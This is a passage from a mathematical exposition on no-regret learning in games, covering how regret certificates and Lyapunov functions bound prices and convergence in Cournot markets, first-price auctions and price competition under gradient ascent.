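$$2d_1^2+2d_2^2+2d_1d_2=d_1^2+d_2^2+(d_1+d_2)^2\ \ge\ d_1^2+d_2^2.$$

So μ = 1, and

$$\mathbb E(d_1^2+d_2^2)\le\frac{\tilde R_1+\tilde R_2}{T}.$$

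In the alternating CCE, the firm producing 1/3 + δ could raise its profit by producing slightly less, and the firm producing 1/3 − δ by producing slightly more. Each firm's profit slope points towards 1/3 in every round, and its linearised regret is δ² per round. Gradient ascent would not keep the firms in this pattern.

For gradient ascent on this game, L = 1 and G = 2, so the mean squared distance from equilibrium is at most $4/\sqrt T$, or 0.004 after a million rounds. Gradient ascent actually converges much faster. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least 10 per cent each round.

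Low swap regret is also enough. Consider the rule "whatever you were going to produce, move halfway towards 1/3". The two firms' gains from it add up to

$$\tfrac14(d_1^2+d_2^2)+\tfrac12(d_1+d_2)^2,$$

so a multiplier of 4 on this rule gives $\mathbb E(d_1^2+d_2^2)\le4(S_1+S_2)/T$. The rule asks for different changes at high and low output, which no single fixed output can do. If the rule instead moves output only a small fraction of the way, the gain per unit of that fraction approaches the linearised gain.

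Low external regret is not enough here because production is free. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) characterises the CCEs of a family of Cournot markets. A distribution of outputs is a CCE exactly when the mean outputs form a Nash equilibrium, total output in each market never varies, and each firm's expected cost equals its cost at its mean output. When costs are zero or linear, the last condition always holds, so firms can alternate between output levels while keeping each market's total fixed. When costs are strictly convex, varying output raises a firm's expected cost, so the last condition forces each firm to produce the same amount every time.

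The certificate shows how much the curvature matters. If each firm pays $\kappa x_i^2$ to produce $x_i$, equilibrium output becomes 1/(3 + 2κ), and the gains from always producing it add up to $(d_1+d_2)^2+\kappa(d_1^2+d_2^2)$, with $d_i$ now measured from the new equilibrium. External regret then gives

$$\mathbb E(d_1^2+d_2^2)\le\frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{\kappa}.$$

The certificate constant is 2/κ, which grows without limit as the cost becomes linear.

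### A first-price auction in which low regret is not enough

Learners with low external regret at least reach the equilibrium price in the Cournot duopoly, but in a first-price auction the price can stay far below equilibrium. Two buyers each value an item at 1 and know this about each other. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid. In a Nash equilibrium both bid 1, so the seller's revenue is 1 and the buyers earn nothing.

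Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, construct a CCE in which both buyers always submit the same bid b, and each wins half the time at every price. The common bid is random, and the probability that it is at most b is

$$F(b)=\frac{e^{-1}}{1-b}\quad\text{for }0\le b\le1-\frac1e.$$

The bid is exactly 0 with probability 1/e, or 37 per cent, and never exceeds 0.63. The average price is

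$$\int_0^{1-1/e}\big(1-F(b)\big)\,db=1-\frac1e-\frac1e\int_0^{1-1/e}\frac{db}{1-b}=1-\frac2e\approx0.264,$$

because the last integral is 1. The buyers share the remaining 2/e, so each earns 1/e.

Now suppose one buyer always bids some fixed β instead. This buyer wins with probability at most F(β), the probability that the other's bid is no higher than β, and earns 1 − β after a win. The expected payoff is therefore at most F(β)(1 − β) = 1/e for β up to 1 − 1/e. A higher bid always wins but earns less than 1/e. No fixed bid improves on 1/e, so this is a CCE. F has this form so that the buyer is almost indifferent between all fixed bids from just above zero to 1 − 1/e.

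Feldman and colleagues prove that no CCE of this auction gives the seller less. We can write their bound as a certificate. Since there is a continuum of possible bids, the multipliers form a density. For each buyer, put a density of 1/(1 − β) on the deviation "always bid β", for β between 0 and 1 − 1/e. Let p be the higher of the two actual bids, and let $g_i(\beta)$ be buyer i's gain from the deviation. Then

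$$1-p\ \le\ \frac2e+\sum_{i=1}^2\int_0^{1-1/e}\frac{g_i(\beta)}{1-\beta}\,d\beta.$$

To check this, note that bidding β earns 1 − β whenever it beats the other buyer's bid. After division by 1 − β, the deviation payoffs integrate to the length of the interval from the other buyer's bid up to 1 − 1/e, or zero if that bid is higher. Neither bid exceeds p, so the two lengths add up to at least 2(1 − 1/e − p). The buyers' actual payoffs add up to 1 − p, and each density integrates to 1, so subtracting the actual payoffs leaves at least 1 − p on the right side. Averaging over the rounds gives

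$$\text{average revenue}\ \ge\ 1-\frac2e-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2.$$

The certificate constant is only 2, and the bound becomes nearly exact after a modest number of rounds, but it approaches 0.264 rather than the Nash revenue of 1. The CCE above has revenue 0.264, so no certificate based on external regret can guarantee more.

This CCE is not a correlated equilibrium, because a buyer told to bid 0 knows that the other is too, and would win for certain by bidding slightly more. Feldman and colleagues show that every correlated equilibrium of the auction gives the same outcome as some mixture of pure Nash equilibria, so the price is always 1. Buyers with low swap regret must therefore approach the equilibrium price, but the bound on how quickly they do so can have a large constant, as in Ipsen and Skoulakis's result.

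Adding buyers also reduces the problem. With n buyers who all value the item at 1, the lowest revenue in any CCE is $1-n/e^{n-1}$. This is 0.59 for three buyers, 0.80 for four and 0.91 for five.

This can also happen when the buyers' values differ. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which one buyer values the item at 1 and the other at 2. In every Nash equilibrium the second buyer wins and pays at least 1. In their CCE the first buyer wins 4 per cent of the time, and the average price is about 0.91. Across all such auctions, the winner's value in a CCE averages at least 81 per cent of the highest value if nobody bids above their own value, and at least 63 per cent if buyers may do so.

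*Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to an item whose value is random but the same for all buyers. The lowest revenue again comes from a CCE in which all buyers submit the same bid. A buyer's payoff from a fixed deviation depends on the others only through their highest bid. One can therefore replace unequal bids with a common, lower bid in a way that keeps the payoffs from deviating the same on average and raises the buyers' payoffs from following the recommendation.

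For example, suppose the value is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two buyers both observe it. If both bid a third of the value, each earns 1/6 on average, and no fixed bid earns more. The seller receives 1/6 on average for an item worth 1/2 on average. Zhang shows that the lowest CCE revenue is zero in a second-price auction but positive in a first-price auction whenever the value is uncertain. When the buyers have private values, whether a CCE can stay far from equilibrium depends on how those values are distributed.

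## When is a dual solution a Lyapunov function?

Two Cournot firms using gradient ascent would not keep taking turns supplying the market, but no certificate based on external regret can rule that pattern out. A stronger bound needs constraints derived from the dynamics of gradient ascent.

If all players use gradient ascent with the same small step sizes, their strategies roughly follow the differential equation

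$$\frac{dx_i}{d\tau}=v_i(x),$$

where τ is continuous time and $v_i(x)$ is the gradient of player i's own payoff without any part that would push $x_i$ out of its allowed set. Let h be any smooth function of the strategy profile. When play passes through x, h changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}(x)=\sum_i\big\langle\nabla_ih(x),v_i(x)\big\rangle.$$

The average of this rate over a period of play is the total change in h divided by the elapsed time, which tends to zero as the period grows because h is bounded. Ahunbay calls a distribution σ over strategy profiles a stationary CCE if the average of dh/dτ under σ is exactly zero for every h in a chosen family.

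### The dual programme

To bound the average of a target c, we look for the stationary CCE in which it is largest:

$$\text{maximise}\ \ \mathbb E_{x\sim\sigma}[c(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{x\sim\sigma}\Big[\frac{dh}{d\tau}(x)\Big]=0\ \text{ for every }h.$$

This linear programme has infinitely many unknowns, because σ is a distribution over a continuum of mixed-strategy profiles, and one constraint for every function h. The constraints are equations, so their multipliers can have either sign. A weighted sum of functions is again a function, so we can merge all the multipliers into a single h. The dual programme is then to find the smallest γ for which some h satisfies

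$$c(x)+\frac{dh}{d\tau}(x)\le\gamma\quad\text{for every }x.$$

h must fall at a rate of at least c − γ where c is above γ, and it may rise where c is below γ. Since h is bounded, c cannot stay well above γ for long without also spending time below it. Ahunbay calls such an h a generalised Lyapunov function.

Weak duality took one line for finite games. In infinite dimensions, it can depend on which spaces of distributions and multipliers we allow. The velocity $v_i$ also jumps where a path reaches the boundary of the strategy set. For the purpose of bounding play, Ahunbay avoids these difficulties by checking the inequality along the path itself. The path has a derivative at almost every time, so the integral of dh/dτ is the change in h, and

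$$\frac1{\bar\tau}\int_0^{\bar\tau}c(x(\tau))\,d\tau\ \le\ \gamma+\frac{h(x(0))-h(x(\bar\tau))}{\bar\tau}.$$

This holds for one particular path over any length of time $\bar\tau$, without any limit or abstract duality theorem.

Ahunbay's Theorem 5.1 carries the bound over to gradient ascent in rounds. Suppose that all players use the step sizes $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$, that c and the payoff gradients do not change abruptly, and that each strategy set is a box, a simplex or a set with a smooth boundary of bounded curvature. If γ and h satisfy the dual inequality, then

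$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(x^t)\ \le\ \gamma+\tilde O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}\Big),$$

where the tilde hides a logarithm of T. The logarithm appears only if we weight the rounds by their step sizes instead of equally. The error comes from the telescoping sum of changes in h, plus a correction for the discrete steps. Its main part is proportional to $G_h$, the largest length of the gradient of h, which takes over the role of the certificate constant.

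### When γ is zero

Now suppose that the game has a unique equilibrium $x^*$, that c is the squared distance $\|x-x^*\|^2$, and that some h satisfies the dual inequality with γ = 0. Then

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}(x)\le-\|x-x^*\|^2,$$

so h falls along every path until the path reaches the equilibrium. This is a Lyapunov function in the usual sense.

The inequality also proves that play converges, not only on average. The integral of the squared distance to $x^*$ along a path cannot exceed the range of h, so the path must come arbitrarily close to $x^*$. Since h decreases along every path, $x^*$ is its unique minimizer. Once h is close to its minimum it cannot rise again, so the path stays near $x^*$.

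The certificate for strongly monotone games is an example, with $h=\|x-x^*\|^2/(2\mu)$. For the Cournot duopoly, where μ = 1, this gives

$$\|x-x^*\|^2+\frac{dh}{d\tau}\le-(d_1+d_2)^2\le0,$$

where $d_i$ is firm i's deviation from equilibrium output.

### Regret certificates are quadratic Lyapunov functions

The multipliers of an ordinary CCE certificate also define a function of this kind. Let $e_b$ be the mixed strategy that always plays b, and set

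$$h(x)=\sum_i\sum_{b\in A_i}\lambda_i(b)\cdot\tfrac12\|x_i-e_b\|^2.$$

Moving from $x_i$ towards $e_b$ changes player i's payoff at the rate

$$\big\langle e_b-x_i,\nabla_iu_i(x)\big\rangle=u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x),$$

because the payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. This is the gain from always playing b. Gradient ascent therefore reduces $\tfrac12\|x_i-e_b\|^2$ at least as fast as the player would gain from b, and the projection can only help, since $e_b$ is itself an allowed strategy. Multiplying by $\lambda_i(b)$ and adding up gives

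$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}(x)\le-\sum_i\sum_b\lambda_i(b)\big(u_i(b,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big)\le\gamma-c(x).$$

The last step follows from averaging the certificate condition over the actions the players draw from x. So every CCE certificate is also a Lyapunov certificate with the same γ, and the gradient of h is at most √2 times the certificate constant. A smoothness bound on welfare is the case where the players have equal weights and each $e_b$ is their part of the optimal profile.

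Consider again the two-by-two game with equilibrium (U, L) and multipliers 3 and 1. If p is the probability of D and q the probability of R, then $h=3p^2+q^2$. Inside the strategy set, p falls at the constant rate 1/2 and q changes at the rate (3p − 1)/2, so

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}=-3p-q+3pq.$$

Adding the probability of leaving (U, L), which is p + q − pq, gives −2p(1 − q), which is never positive. Without the factor 3, the function would be $p^2+q^2$, which rises at p = 1 and q = 0.9 because player 2 is learning to play R against D. With the factor 3, player 1's progress towards U outweighs player 2's temporary move away from L.

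Ahunbay proves that a dual solution is a Lyapunov function whenever the CCE is unique and pure. A finite game has a single CCE, concentrated on one profile $x^*$, exactly when $x^*$ is a pure Nash equilibrium and one can prove that continuous-time gradient ascent converges to $x^*$ using a Lyapunov function of the form $\sum_iC_i\|x_i-x_i^*\|^2$ with positive weights $C_i$.

### Matching pennies

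Matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium, and gradient ascent cycles around it. Let $x_i$ be twice player i's probability of heads, minus 1, so that $x_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and the equilibrium is (0, 0). If player 2 wants the coins to match, then $u_1=-x_1x_2$ and $u_2=x_1x_2$, and away from the edges of the square

$$\frac{dx_1}{d\tau}=-x_2,\qquad\frac{dx_2}{d\tau}=x_1.$$

Play moves around the equilibrium in a circle. A circle of radius r ≤ 1 fits inside the square, so play stays on it forever. On a larger circle, play hits an edge of the square, slides along the edge until it reaches the unit circle, and follows that circle from then on.

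The average strategies still converge to the equilibrium, as in any two-player zero-sum game, and here a dual solution gives a short proof. For a path inside the unit circle, let $c=x_1$ and $h=-x_2$. Then $c + dh/d\tau = 0$, so the average of $x_1$ over a time $\bar\tau$ is the change in $x_2$ divided by $\bar\tau$, which is at most $2/\bar\tau$. Reversing the signs gives the lower bound, and the same argument works for the other player.

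How far from the equilibrium do the players stay? Take the squared radius $c=x_1^2+x_2^2$ as the target. Regret certificates prove nothing about it, because the uniform distribution over the four corners of the square is a CCE with a squared radius of 2, the largest possible value. Ahunbay's family of functions does better. With the sign adapted to an upper bound, h is zero inside the unit circle, and outside it

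$$h(x)=\frac{10M(r-1)^2}{1+M(r-1)}\,\varphi(x),$$

where M is a parameter and φ(x) is the angle that play still has to turn before it reaches the next axis. As play turns, φ shrinks at rate 1, so h falls at a rate equal to the fraction in front of φ. On an edge, h falls at least half as fast as that. If M is large, the fraction is close to 10(r − 1) except very near the circle. Since $r^2-1$ is at most 2.42(r − 1) in the square, h falls fast enough to offset the excess of the squared radius over 1. Very close to the circle it falls too slowly, which leaves a small gap:

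$$\gamma=1+\frac{2}{5M-2}.$$

With M = 100, γ is about 1.004.

As M grows, γ shrinks and the gradient of h stays below 16, so the error term in Theorem 5.1 does not grow. Letting M go to infinity then proves that the mean squared radius after T rounds is at most $1+O(\log T/\sqrt T)$. With the constants from Ahunbay's theorem, the bound exceeds 1 by about $190/\sqrt T$ when all rounds count equally. Since the squared radius never exceeds 2, the bound is informative only after about 36,000 rounds.

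The bound cannot go below 1, because play on the unit circle stays there. The bound also doesn't mean that play gets close to the equilibrium. Each step of gradient ascent that needs no projection multiplies the squared radius by $1+\eta_t^2$, so play spirals outwards. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$, it reaches an edge from any starting point except the equilibrium, and from then on the radius is never below 1. This and the upper bound imply that the mean squared radius converges to 1. The radius is 1 when, for example, one player always chooses heads and the other mixes evenly.

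Ahunbay uses similar functions to show that average play becomes nearly symmetric under rotation. For a target such as $r^k\sin(k\theta)$, where θ is the angle around the equilibrium and k is a positive whole number, $h=r^k\cos(k\theta)/k$ makes c + dh/dτ zero away from the edges. Adding a multiple of the earlier h handles the edges. The long-run average of every such target is therefore zero, so play spends equal time in all directions.

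### Dual solutions that are not Lyapunov functions

The multipliers in a swap-regret certificate don't combine into a function in this way. Replacing b with b′ moves $x_i$ in the direction $x_i(b)(e_{b'}-e_b)$. When a player has three or more actions, this direction is generally not the gradient of any function. Adding up the multipliers then gives a vector field (a direction of movement at each x), not a function h that could decrease along a path.

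If such a certificate proves that $x^*$ is the only equilibrium, the vector field forms an acute angle with the payoff gradients everywhere except at $x^*$. Define the players' regret against the field as the average rate at which they would gain, in total, by moving along it. The certificate restricts any distribution in which this regret is low, but it does not imply that gradient ascent converges.

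Matching pennies shows the difference. Consider the deviation that moves the strategies in the direction

$$f(x)=(-x_1-x_2,\ x_1-x_2).$$

The resulting rate of gain, summed over the players, is $x_1^2+x_2^2$. This is a dual solution with γ = 0 for the squared radius, so any distribution with no regret against f must be concentrated on the equilibrium. Gradient ascent nevertheless keeps circling. Its regret is sure to vanish only against a field that is the gradient of some function h, because the rate of gain inside the strategy set is then dh/dτ, which averages out to zero over time. The field f is not the gradient of any function.

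Ahunbay describes a different algorithm that does have vanishing regret against f and a few related deviations. In each round, it combines the deviations, weighted by their past regret, and plays a point that the combination leaves unchanged. For deviations like f, finding this point means minimising a convex quadratic function. But player 1's deviation under f depends on player 2's current strategy, so a central program has to run the algorithm for both players.

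### Long-run averages outside game theory

People bounded averages with functions of the state before applying the idea to games. In 2008, Glynn and Zeevi's *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes* did this for Markov processes, which move at random and whose future depends only on their current state. It bounds the long-run average of a function f by finding another function g whose expected rate of change satisfies an inequality involving f. The method covers Markov chains and diffusions, including diffusions that reflect off a boundary. Gradient ascent in continuous time is a Markov process without randomness, and Ahunbay takes the name "Lyapunov function" for dual solutions from Glynn and Zeevi. Ahunbay adds error bounds for processes that follow the dynamics only approximately, as gradient ascent in rounds does.

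For ordinary differential equations, *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves strong duality, meaning that the best γ equals the largest long-run average on any path. The best functions also help locate the paths that attain this average. If γ is close to the average of c on a path, then c + dh/dτ must be close to γ most of the time. In matching pennies, c + dh/dτ is close to γ only near the unit circle, so any path whose mean squared radius is close to 1 must spend most of its time there.

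*Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents* (2022) notes that the best bound can be a limit that no single function attains. Matching pennies is an example. A function that proved a bound of exactly 1 would have to be constant on the unit circle and, just outside it, fall at a rate of at least about 2(r − 1) as play turns. Its outward slope at the circle would then drop by at least π in every quarter turn. No function can do this, because the slope must return to its starting value after a full turn.

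### Searching for certificates by computer

Constructing h by hand is laborious even for matching pennies. When c, h and the velocity are polynomials, a computer can search for h instead. The dual inequality requires γ − c − dh/dτ to be non-negative throughout the strategy set. This is hard to check directly, but it holds if the expression is a sum of squares. In the Cournot duopoly, the expression is the single square $(d_1+d_2)^2$ when no projection is active. Searching for a polynomial h that makes the expression a sum of squares is a semidefinite programme, an extension of linear programming in which the unknowns include matrices. Because the inequality only has to hold on the strategy set, the programme may also add sums of squares multiplied by the constraints that define the set.

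Kuntz, Ottobre and colleagues bounded long-run averages of random processes in *Bounding Stationary Averages of Polynomial Diffusions via Semidefinite Programming* (2016). *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimisation* (2019) locates the cycles with the most extreme averages in a simplified model of a fluid flow.

*Stability Beyond Minty* (Höhener and Bichler, 2026) applies the method to price competition among two to four firms. Each firm knows its own cost, which lies between 0 and 1, and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. A strategy is a pricing function that maps the firm's cost to a price. The equilibrium pricing function is a straight line. For example, when two firms have uniformly distributed costs and demand does not depend on the price, a firm with cost k charges (1 + k)/2. Höhener and Bichler approximate the pricing functions by two to four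 straight segments, so a strategy is a list of slopes that can still represent the equilibrium exactly.

Höhener and Bichler prove that the squared distance to equilibrium, the usual choice in convergence proofs, is not a Lyapunov function even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium when firms can choose any increasing pricing function. In their counterexample, they take the equilibrium pricing function, which is a line, and make it slightly flatter and then slightly steeper over two short intervals at the lowest costs. At this strategy, the payoff gradient moves the firms further from the line.

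They then searched for other polynomials in 81 versions of the game, which differ in the number of firms and segments, the cost distribution and the demand curve. They combined each version with gradient ascent and with two other learning rules, which rescale each slope's gradient according to the slope's current value. A solver returned a polynomial in all 243 cases, including 111 in which exact arithmetic confirms that the squared distance can rise. A quadratic was always enough for gradient ascent, but where the squared distance fails, the quadratic has to weight the slopes differently or include products of them. One of the other rules sometimes needed polynomials of degree six.

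Such a polynomial guarantees that the firms' strategies converge to the equilibrium from any starting point, even with random errors in the gradients if the step sizes shrink suitably. But the solver works with rounded numbers, so Höhener and Bichler treat its output as candidates to be checked further. In six cases, the required rate of decrease was rounded to zero, which is too weak to prove convergence. In 15 others, the rate was positive but below 0.00001. The programmes also grow quickly with the number of segments, and the largest had 181,800 variables.

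*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener, 2026) gives a proof for first-price auctions and for price competition with fixed demand that covers bidding and pricing functions of any increasing shape. It uses the largest deviation from the equilibrium strategy, over all costs or values, as the Lyapunov function. In an auction with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, for example, the equilibrium bid is half the value. Let y(v) be the deviation from this bid for a bidder with value v. Learning shifts the deviations towards higher values and also shrinks them. Where the deviation is largest in the interior, y is flat, so the shift has no effect and only the shrinking remains. The largest deviation therefore falls, although the mean squared deviation can rise.

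The proof also shows that if the density of the values is at least f, the largest deviation falls like $e^{-f\tau}$ for two bidders and like $\tau^{-1/(n-2)}$ for n ≥ 3. This result and the computer search both assume that all players share one strategy and update it together, so they don't show whether firms or bidders who learn separately would converge.

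## Which deviations does gradient ascent rule out in finite games?

The Lyapunov functions for matching pennies and for price competition each work for only one game. Ahunbay and Bichler looked for functions that work in every finite game. They found that quadratic functions correspond to deviations of the familiar kind, in which a player replaces some actions with others, and that a player who uses gradient ascent has vanishing regret against these deviations. In a semicoarse correlated equilibrium (semicoarse equilibrium for short), no player gains from any of them.

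### Three actions

A player with actions 1, 2 and 3 can move probability between them in six ways, three clockwise (1→2, 2→3, 3→1) and three anticlockwise (1→3, 3→2, 2→1). In a correlated equilibrium, none of these moves gains on average. Gradient ascent does not guarantee this, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose both players start from the same mixed strategy near the equilibrium and follow gradient ascent in continuous time. Their strategies stay equal and circle the equilibrium forever. When one player leans towards rock, so does the other, so a player gains by replacing rock with paper. The average gain per unit of time is r²/2 on a circle of radius r, or 1/12 on the largest circle that fits into the strategy set.

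Gradient ascent has vanishing regret only against deviations that are gradients of functions (see the previous section). A single move, such as rock to paper, is not the gradient of a function, but a clockwise move paired with an anticlockwise move at the same rate is. There are nine such pairs. The table gives one of each kind, and renumbering the actions gives the rest.

| Deviation | Moves | Function |
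|---|---|---|
| Constant: always play 1 | 2→1 and 3→1 | $-\tfrac12\lVert x-e_1\rVert^2$ |
| Scatter: replace 1 with 2 or 3 at random | 1→2 and 1→3 | $-\tfrac34x(1)^2$ |
| Exchange: replace 1 with 2, and 2 with 1 | 1→2 and 2→1 | $-\tfrac12\big(x(1)-x(2)\big)^2$ |

The negative of each function is an h in the sense of the previous section, so the player's average gain from the deviation must vanish.

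The nine pairs give a quick test. For each player, take the clockwise move with the largest average gain and the anticlockwise move with the largest average gain. The distribution is a semicoarse equilibrium exactly when these two gains add up to at most zero for every player. A CE passes because all six gains are at most zero. A CCE only has to satisfy the three constant pairs. So every CE is a semicoarse equilibrium and every semicoarse equilibrium is a CCE. (Ahunbay and Bichler state the first inclusion the wrong way round in places. Their deviations are a subset of those for CE, which makes their set of equilibria larger.)

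Both inclusions can be strict. In the altered rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of −6 for ties, alternating between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors) is a CCE. It is not a semicoarse equilibrium, because exchanging rock and paper gains 1 per round. When a player never uses one of the three actions, both moves out of that action gain exactly zero, one in each direction, so all six gains must be at most zero to pass the test, as in a CE. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players who rotate through (rock, rock), (paper, paper) and (scissors, scissors) use all three actions. Each move to the winning action gains 1/3 and each move the other way loses 1/3, so the sum is zero and the rotation is a semicoarse equilibrium but not a CE.

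A semicoarse equilibrium can include a strictly dominated action. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game, where C is strictly dominated, the rotation through (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) gives a semicoarse equilibrium, with C played in a third of the rounds. The alternation between (A, A) and (C, C) does not, because nobody plays B. Gradient ascent would not keep rotating in this game, because both players climb the same payoff function, but the quadratic functions are not enough to prove this.

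### Any number of actions

Ahunbay and Bichler prove that, for any number of actions, two families generate all the deviations of this kind:

- Choose a set S of actions. Whenever you would play an action in S, play a uniformly random action outside S instead.
- Arrange some of the actions in a cycle. Whenever you would play one of them, play one of its two neighbours instead, each with probability 1/2.

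We call the members of the first family scatter deviations. A scatter deviation is a constant deviation if S contains all actions but one. A cycle of two actions is an exchange. Longer cycles add no new constraints, because the gain from a longer cycle is half the sum of the gains from exchanging each pair of neighbours. Ahunbay and Bichler also show that the list is complete, in that for any other rule that replaces each action according to fixed probabilities, there is a game in which gradient ascent cycles in continuous time and the player's regret against that rule stays positive.

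Explicit bounds on the gains appear in Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*. If player i uses gradient ascent with non-increasing step sizes, and $G_i$ is the largest length of the player's payoff gradient, any scatter deviation gains at most

$$\frac{8}{T\eta_T}+\frac{4G_i^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t$$

per round. For an exchange, 6 replaces 4. With the best constant step size, both are at most $13.9\,G_i/\sqrt T$. These bounds hold whatever the other players do, and the players need not use the same step sizes, whereas the bound for general h in the previous section requires all players to use the same ones.

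An example by Ahunbay and Bichler shows why scatter deviations are useful. The column player chooses L, M or R, and earns 0.1 from L if Row plays T, 0.1 from R if Row plays B, and 0 otherwise. Row's payoff is always 0. In a CCE the column player can choose M half the time if it matches Row perfectly in the other rounds. Replacing M with L or R at random gains 0.05 on average whatever Row plays, so a multiplier of 20 on this deviation is a certificate with γ = 0. With the best constant step size, the probability of M is at most $22.6/\sqrt T$, which falls to 1 per cent after 5.1 million rounds. M actually disappears much sooner. Every gradient step lowers its probability by at least η/30 until it reaches 0, and the step size η for 5.1 million rounds is 0.00625, so the player stops choosing M within 4,800 rounds.

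### The linear programme

A semicoarse certificate is a certificate with multipliers $\lambda_i(b,b')$ on replacements, as for swap regret, with one restriction. The multipliers must split into a symmetric part and a part that depends only on the new action:

$$\lambda_i(b,b')=s_i(b,b')+r_i(b'),\qquad s_i(b,b')=s_i(b',b),\qquad\lambda_i(b,b')\ge0.$$

If s = 0, these are the multipliers of a CCE certificate. Without the restriction, they are those of a CE certificate. Let $\Lambda_i$ be the total multiplier on player i's scatter and exchange deviations after we decompose λ into them. Then

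$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma_T}[c(a)]\ \le\ \gamma+\sum_i\Lambda_i\,\frac{13.9\,G_i}{\sqrt T}.$$

A player with 51 actions has more than 10¹⁵ possible sets S. The programme avoids listing them by using the unknowns s and r, whose number grows only with the square of the number of actions. For two players with 51 actions each, Ahunbay and Bichler's programme for the worst semicoarse equilibrium has 10,251 variables and 5,203 constraints. They found that its dual, which searches for γ, s and r, is more numerically stable.

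### Price competition

In Ahunbay and Bichler's version of Bertrand competition, N firms choose prices from the grid {0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1}. The firm with the lowest price p serves the whole demand D(p), and tied firms share it equally. The firms know each other's costs per unit. If two firms have the lowest cost, competition should push the price down to about that cost.

Low external regret does not ensure this. Suppose two firms have no costs and face demand D(p) = 1 − p. We can build a CCE like the one with revenue 0.264 in the first-price auction. Both firms always charge the same random price, which exceeds q with probability 0.092/(q(1 − q)) for q between 0.10 and 0.50, and equals the monopoly price of 0.50 with the remaining probability. Each firm earns 0.092, and no fixed price would earn more. The average price is 0.30, although the only equilibrium price is 0. With n = 50, Ahunbay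 and Bichler computed the semicoarse equilibrium with the largest mean squared prices, in which both firms always charge 0.02, one step above cost.

They prove this whenever at least two firms share the lowest cost k and the profit function (p − k)D(p) is strictly concave. Every combination of prices with positive probability in a semicoarse equilibrium is then a pure Nash equilibrium, in which at least two of these firms charge k or one price step above k.

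The proof constructs the dual multipliers one price at a time. It uses the scatter deviations, in which a firm whose price is not among the j lowest prices above cost picks one of those j at random. The hard case is when both firms charge the same price above cost. With linear demand and n = 50, a firm that serves the whole market earns 49/2500 at a price of 0.02, 96/2500 at 0.04 and 141/2500 at 0.06.

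- If both firms charge 0.04, they earn 96 together. Each could earn 49 by moving to 0.02, so the gains add up to 2.
- If both charge 0.06, moving to 0.02 loses 43 in total, because the price cut is too deep. A random choice between 0.02 and 0.04 gains 49 + 96 − 141 = 4. With a multiplier 11.25 times as large as the one on the deeper cut, the weighted sum is again 2.

The construction continues up to the monopoly price. At each step, strict concavity ensures that the newest deviation has a positive total gain, so a large enough multiplier can offset the losses from the deeper cuts. The multipliers grow quickly. In this example, the recursion gives a total of about 8 × 10⁸ per firm, and the resulting bound is uninformative before round 10²⁰. The proof is not optimized to keep the multipliers small.

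If demand does not depend on the price, profit is linear, so it is not strictly concave. Two firms that both charge three steps above cost then earn 3 in total, in units of one step. If either firm alone switched to choosing at random between one and two steps above cost, it would earn 1.5 on average, so the two firms' gains add up to zero. With three firms, the gains add up to 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, which is positive, and the proof works. Ahunbay and Bichler therefore need three firms with the lowest cost when profit is only weakly concave.

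### Why the grid matters

A first-price auction with known values is the same game as price competition with constant demand, since bidding b for an item worth 1 is like charging 1 − b. So three bidders who share the highest value reach a Nash equilibrium, but the argument fails for two. For two bidders who value the item at 1 and bid in steps of 1/50, Ahunbay and Bichler computed a semicoarse equilibrium with bids far below 1.

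They then replaced the bids 0, 1/n, 2/n, … with their squares, which puts more of the bids near zero. The computed semicoarse equilibria now had both bids within one step of 1. CCEs and CEs stay the same if we add a copy of an action, but semicoarse equilibria can change. This is because scatter deviations choose uniformly among the actions outside S, so they are more likely to choose an action that has copies. Gradient ascent is also sensitive to copies, because it adjusts each one separately.

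Ahunbay and Bichler generalize this by giving each price a weight and letting scatter deviations choose among prices in proportion to their weights. This describes the outcome of gradient ascent when each player first rescales the probabilities according to the square roots of the weights. If the weights strictly increase with price, every outcome is a Nash equilibrium when two firms share the lowest cost and weak concavity holds. In the example with prices three steps above cost, the random choice now slightly favours the higher price, so the total gain is positive. The weights can be almost equal, so an arbitrarily small distortion of gradient ascent is enough. But as the distortion shrinks, the gains also shrink and the multipliers grow without limit.

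### Cubic functions

Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin removed the need for a distortion. In their auction, bidder i values the item at a whole number $v_i$, with $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge v_N$, and bids a whole number from 0 to $v_i-1$.

Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and both bid 3. Each wins half the time and earns 3.5 on average. If one of them instead picks a bid from 4 to 9 at random, this bidder always wins and earns (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/6 = 3.5. The deviation gains exactly nothing. It would gain if it favoured the lower bids, so the authors tilt it by multiplying the quadratic function by a linear factor:

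$$\psi(x)=-\Big(1-\sum_{a\notin S}w(a)x(a)\Big)\left(\frac{x(S)^2}{2m}+\frac12\sum_{a\in S}x(a)^2\right).$$

Here x(S) is the total probability of S, m is the number of actions outside S, and the tilts w(a) sum to zero. If every tilt lies between −2/(m + 1) and 1, the gradient of this cubic function never points out of the strategy set, so gradient ascent has vanishing regret against it.

For the two bidders, let S contain the bids from 0 to 3, with a tilt of 1/2 for bid 4 and −1/10 for each bid from 5 to 9. A bidder who always bids 3 then moves to 4 with probability about 0.46 and to each higher bid with probability about 0.11. When the opponent bids 3, this raises the bidder's payoff from 3.5 to 4.375. If the bidder bids 3 with probability δ and otherwise bids more, the gain against the same opponent is 0.875δ².

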